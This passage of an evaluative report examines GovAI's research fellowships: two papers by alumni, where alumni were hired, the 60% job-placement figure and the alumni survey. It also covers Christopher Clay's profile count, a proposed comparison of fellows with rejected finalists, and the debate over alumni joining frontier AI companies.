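Two older papers are now mainly of historical interest, because the subjects they helped define have become a normal part of GovAI's work. Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* for technical researchers who wanted to help with policy. Bucknall was a Research Scholar, but the paper had many authors from other institutions. The paper defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, and arranges unsolved problems in a grid. One side lists what people might need to govern: data, computing power, models and their deployment. The other lists the abilities they would need, such as assessing a system or verifying a claim about it.

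The paper mapped the field rather than offering solutions. It gave researchers a shared name for scattered work and specific problems to pick from. GovAI now lists technical governance among its regular research areas and credits past scholars with helping to define it, probably referring in part to this paper.

Much of AI policy tries to control which systems companies build and who can use them. That gets harder as more developers become able to build the same systems, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by former Winter Fellow Jamie Bernardi and co-authors including GovAI staff, argues that society should also prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway. Society could make harmful uses less likely, defend against them, or repair the damage afterwards. With election manipulation, for instance, this might mean punishing those responsible,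 teaching voters to recognize fakes, or rerunning a compromised vote.

The argument is persuasive as long as defenses can keep up, which is doubtful for the most dangerous capabilities because preparing for a biological attack takes years and a new model can spread in days. GovAI has since taken up the subject, which it calls AI resilience, and planned to make it a new research area in 2026. GovAI does not attribute that decision to Bernardi's paper, and many others were making similar arguments by then.

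## Alumni careers and the evidence that the programs help

Most Seasonal Fellows have no work on GovAI's list of publications, but that may not matter much. In its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI says half of its mission is to "develop and place" people who can ease shortages of expertise. By that standard, alumni's jobs matter more than their papers.

### Where alumni go

In its reports for 2024 and 2025, GovAI names some of the places that hired its alumni, and lists fellows and scholars separately.

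| Type of employer | Seasonal Fellows | Research Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Government | UK AI Security Institute; UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | UK AI Security Institute; EU AI Office |
| Industry | Google DeepMind; Anthropic; Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind; Microsoft |
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | RAND; Future of Life Institute; French Center for AI Safety; Foundation for American Innovation; Institute for Law and AI; Safe AI Forum | Demos; Centre for Long-Term Resilience |

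The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that implements the AI Act, and the Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies. Ben Garfinkel also mentions the US Senate as a destination in 2025, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* adds OpenAI, but neither says which program those alumni attended.

These lists of highlights give no numbers, so one alumnus at the Department of Commerce would look the same as ten at Google DeepMind. They also leave out anyone who went back to an old job or could not find a new one.

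Some scholars stay at GovAI. Of the 11 who joined in 2025, Zaheed Kara is now a Research Fellow and two are still scholars, according to GovAI's current staff list. Amelia Michael, who wrote the report on data centers, is now at the Center for Technology and Statecraft but remains an adjunct fellow of GovAI. The other seven are no longer on the list.

### Some careers in detail

Lennart Heim's career best fits GovAI's account of its programs. He is a computer engineer who went from Winter Fellow to Research Scholar and then joined GovAI's research staff. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* says he was at RAND, a large American research organization, from January 2024 to December 2025. There he led the team on computing power and taught AI policy at RAND's graduate school. He now works independently in Washington on semiconductors and AI policy, although GovAI's staff list still has him at RAND.

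Heim also trained outside GovAI, in a group of volunteer forecasters that met every two weeks. He told RAND that through forecasting he saw signs of the growing importance of computing power before Nvidia's share price reflected it. With that background, he might well have entered the field without a fellowship, though probably more slowly.

John Halstead rose even further inside GovAI. He went from Research Scholar to Research Fellow in 2025, then took over the team that studies how people might misuse AI, and is now director of research. But when GovAI announced that he would lead the team, it credited him with "extensive experience" in threat modeling and in running research teams, so GovAI hardly trained him from scratch.

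Arthur Goemans has law degrees and has worked for the law firm Allen & Overy and several EU institutions. An undated profile, Bennett School's *Arthur Goemans*, lists him as a former GovAI Summer Fellow, then a research fellow at RAND, and an incoming GovAI Research Scholar. His recent work is on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

A fourth career shows how hard it is to divide credit between programs. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes an alumna called Claire, who took part in ERA, another research fellowship on AI risks, before becoming a Research Scholar at GovAI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft. According to ERA, she calls its fellowship a turning point in her career. GovAI also lists Microsoft among its scholars' destinations, so both programs may be counting the same job.

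### Organizations that alumni started

GovAI credits alumni with launching two organizations, the Safe AI Forum and Trajectory Labs. The Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety, began as a project under FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. It became independent in 2025 and has since hired at least one GovAI fellow. Its executive director, Fynn Heide, is a former Research Scholar who studied AI progress and policy in China while at GovAI. He had already researched Chinese technology policy at three other organizations, according to his FAR.AI profile.

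Trajectory Labs builds safety evaluations for frontier AI companies. It also builds reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that companies use to train a model by rewarding it for success. GovAI does not name the founders, but its advertisement for the scholar position mentions a past scholar who started an organization with the same two products, which is almost certainly Trajectory Labs.

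The two new organizations started by alumni are probably the best evidence that a year at GovAI can change what someone does. Scholars have a salary, colleagues and permission to try an untested idea, a combination that ordinary jobs rarely offer. But two is a small number, and GovAI has not said how many alumni tried to start an organization and failed.

### The 60% figure

A year after finishing the fellowship, about 60% of alumni hold longer-term jobs in AI governance, according to GovAI's report for 2025. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields.

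The definition is fairly strict. The 60% excludes fellows who start a doctorate on AI policy or take a technical job in AI safety. Calvin Duff, a former Foreign Office official who studied Chinese online media as a Winter Fellow, then took a second fellowship at IAPS. That position would probably count as temporary, though he is still in the field.

In its report, GovAI does not say how many alumni it traced or how long a role must last to count as longer-term. It published the figure in early 2026, so only people who had finished by early 2025 could have reached the one-year mark. GovAI's published counts for 2019, 2020 and 2022 to 2024 add up to 84 fellows, and there may have been a few more in 2021. The figure therefore covers about 100 people at most, all from before the DC Fellowship and the Applied Track existed. GovAI now hosts about that many fellows every year, and they may not do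 as well, because more people are competing for the same jobs.

### The alumni survey

GovAI's other main evidence is its first comprehensive alumni survey, from 2024. The vast majority of respondents thought the fellowship had sped up their careers and significantly increased their future impact. The average respondent estimated that it had saved them a year and raised their impact by 50%.

Those are large benefits for three months' work. But GovAI's report for 2024 gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. Alumni who got good jobs are more likely to answer a survey from the program that helped them, and to rate the program favorably. One high answer can also distort an average. If nine people said the program had saved them six months and one said five and a half years, the mean would be one year, twice what nine of the ten reported.

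The 50% figure is even harder to interpret. "Impact" could mean influence on policy, the number of people helped or the reduction in some risk, so two respondents who both answered 50% may have meant different things. Respondents also had to estimate how their lives would have gone without the fellowship, which nobody can observe.

The survey is more useful as a guide to how the program helps. Alumni reported that the professional contacts they made through GovAI contributed a lot to their later careers. This is believable because people can say who told them about a job more reliably than they can estimate their impact on the world. GovAI responded by putting more work into alumni events and has since hired a head of community and partnerships.

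### Clay's count of public profiles

Christopher Clay has done the closest thing to an independent check. He collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past and current participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, and recorded which other fellowships they had done. Of these people, 118 had taken part in GovAI's programs, more than in any other program except MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers.

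| | GovAI | All nine fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 118 | 647 |
| Did another fellowship | 24 (20.3%) | 139 (21.5%) |
| Did one before | 15 (12.7%) | 80 (12.4%) |
| Did one after | 12 (10.2%) | 72 (11.1%) |

GovAI is close to the average on every measure. About one in ten of its alumni went on to another fellowship, which Clay thought inefficient for programs that are supposed to lead to jobs. Other readers of his results were less worried, since some people may need six months rather than three to change careers. Clay also counted direct moves in either direction between GovAI and other governance programs, and found 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos Network. For some people, then, GovAI is one of several fellowships, and their later careers can't be credited entirely to any one program.

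Clay also estimated that 80% of alumni across the nine programs were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He treats this as a rough indication because he produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. His estimate is compatible with GovAI's 60%, since he used a broader category and did not publish a separate figure for GovAI.

His method depends on people listing a fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field have less reason to list it, which would inflate the 80% figure. He guessed that he had found between a third and a half of all alumni. The share was probably higher for GovAI, unless some of the 118 people he found were Research Scholars, because the organization had hosted only about 160 Seasonal Fellows by the end of 2025.

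### Why a good job rate proves little

Neither GovAI's 60% nor Clay's 80% measures a program's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its participants achieved and what they would have achieved without it.

The published share of fellows who go on to work in AI governance could be the same whether the program helped many of them or very few. Suppose 60 of 100 fellows have jobs in the field a year later. If 20 of those 60 would have found such jobs anyway, the program added 40. If 45 would have, it added 15, and if 58 would have, it added two.

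Many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. GovAI accepts fewer than one in a hundred applicants and chooses them partly for their serious interest in a career in the field, so it selects for the outcome it later measures. Jamie Bernardi, who wrote the paper on societal adaptation as a Winter Fellow, had already co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its AI safety course, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors*. He went on to a research post at IAPS. The fellowship may have helped him write a better paper, but he already knew about AI safety when he joined.

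Selecting strong applicants makes the programs' effect hard to measure, but those applicants can still benefit. The hypothetical railway inspector, for example, might do well in any job but never hear about an opening at the AI Security Institute unless she spent three months among people who work with it.

The programs' benefit to the field as a whole also depends on who else would have been hired. When a fellow gets a job that another good candidate would have taken, the employer gains only the difference in how well the two would do it. This matters less if employers are short of qualified people, as GovAI says they are.

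### Comparing fellows with rejected finalists

A better study would track the careers of applicants whom GovAI interviewed but did not accept. They had already passed the reasoning test and the work test, so they are much more like the fellows than ordinary applicants are.

Researchers at Harvard's People Lab have done this for fellowships that bring people into American public service. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* studied more than 2,000 applicants to four programs, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program. It used online professional profiles to follow applicants' careers for up to 19 years, and compared fellows with finalists who did not take part. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of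 the fellowship.

The team used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed rather than only where each ended up. Suppose the share of GovAI's fellows working in AI governance rose from 10% before applying to 60% a year after the program, while the share of finalists rose from 8% to 43%. The fellows gained 50 percentage points and the finalists 35, so the estimated effect would be 15 points. Subtracting the starting levels removes any fixed difference between the groups. The method fails if the fellows would have gained more even without the program, which is possible because GovAI tries to pick the most promising people.

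GovAI could reduce that problem by looking only at candidates who narrowly passed or narrowly failed the last round. Better still, it could fill the last few places by lottery among candidates it could not choose between, so that only chance decided which of them got in.

The small number of fellows would limit what a comparison could show. GovAI hosted 141 fellows from 2023 to 2025. If it compared them with the same number of finalists and found job rates of 60% for fellows and 45% for finalists, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 27 points. That would be just enough to show that the program had an effect, but not whether the benefit was modest or huge. Adding 100 fellows from 2026, and as many finalists, would narrow the range to about 6 to 24 points.

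If the fellowship mainly saves people a year, as the alumni survey suggests, many finalists should catch up with the fellows, and a comparison after one year would overstate the program's lasting benefit. GovAI would need to repeat the comparison after three or four years. It would also have to record which finalists joined ERA, IAPS or another fellowship instead, because comparing fellows with them would show only how much more GovAI helped than the alternative.

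GovAI is unlikely to match the 30 points that the People Lab found, because the programs in that study exist to bring people into government, while GovAI offers three months of research and some useful contacts. But the same method would work well for GovAI, which has already built a database of its alumni's careers and plans to use it to improve recruitment, selection and career support. Adding the finalists would also provide evidence of how the fellowship affected fellows' careers.

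### Are jobs at AI companies a success?

Even if GovAI proved that it moved people into AI governance, some critics would object that some of them went to AI companies. GovAI says its alumni have taken up "influential roles" at Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as in government departments. Garfinkel's argument about the shortage of experts covers companies as well as governments. When a company has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, the public is better off if someone involved has studied the question. Outside researchers also need people inside companies who will act on their proposals. For instance, the compliance reviews that Aidan Homewood and his colleagues designed would be of little use without company staff willing to commission them and write promises that a reviewer can check.

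The objection is that the companies are creating the risks, and that talented staff help them do it. One reader of Clay's results asked how many alumni worked at frontier companies, at which companies, and how many were now making models more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni in his data, around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety, but he gave no figure for GovAI. His division between safety teams and other teams also fits GovAI's alumni poorly, because someone who writes a company's safety policy or lobbies for the company in Brussels might be on neither a safety team nor a technical one.

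Some critics would object even to jobs on safety teams. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. If he is right, some placements that GovAI counts as successes are mistakes.

The disagreement is about how much such employees can change. An employee who can delay a release or tighten a safety policy may do more good than a dozen outside analysts. Employees without that influence may still make the company more productive and give it an undeserved reputation for caution. Resigning has a downside too, since the replacement may care less about safety. GovAI could make the argument more concrete by publishing how many alumni work at each company, what kinds of roles they hold, and how many have left.

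The same problem arises outside the companies, at Trajectory Labs. Its safety evaluations can show a developer that a model is dangerous, but its training environments could make a model safer or simply more capable, depending on which tasks the developer rewards.
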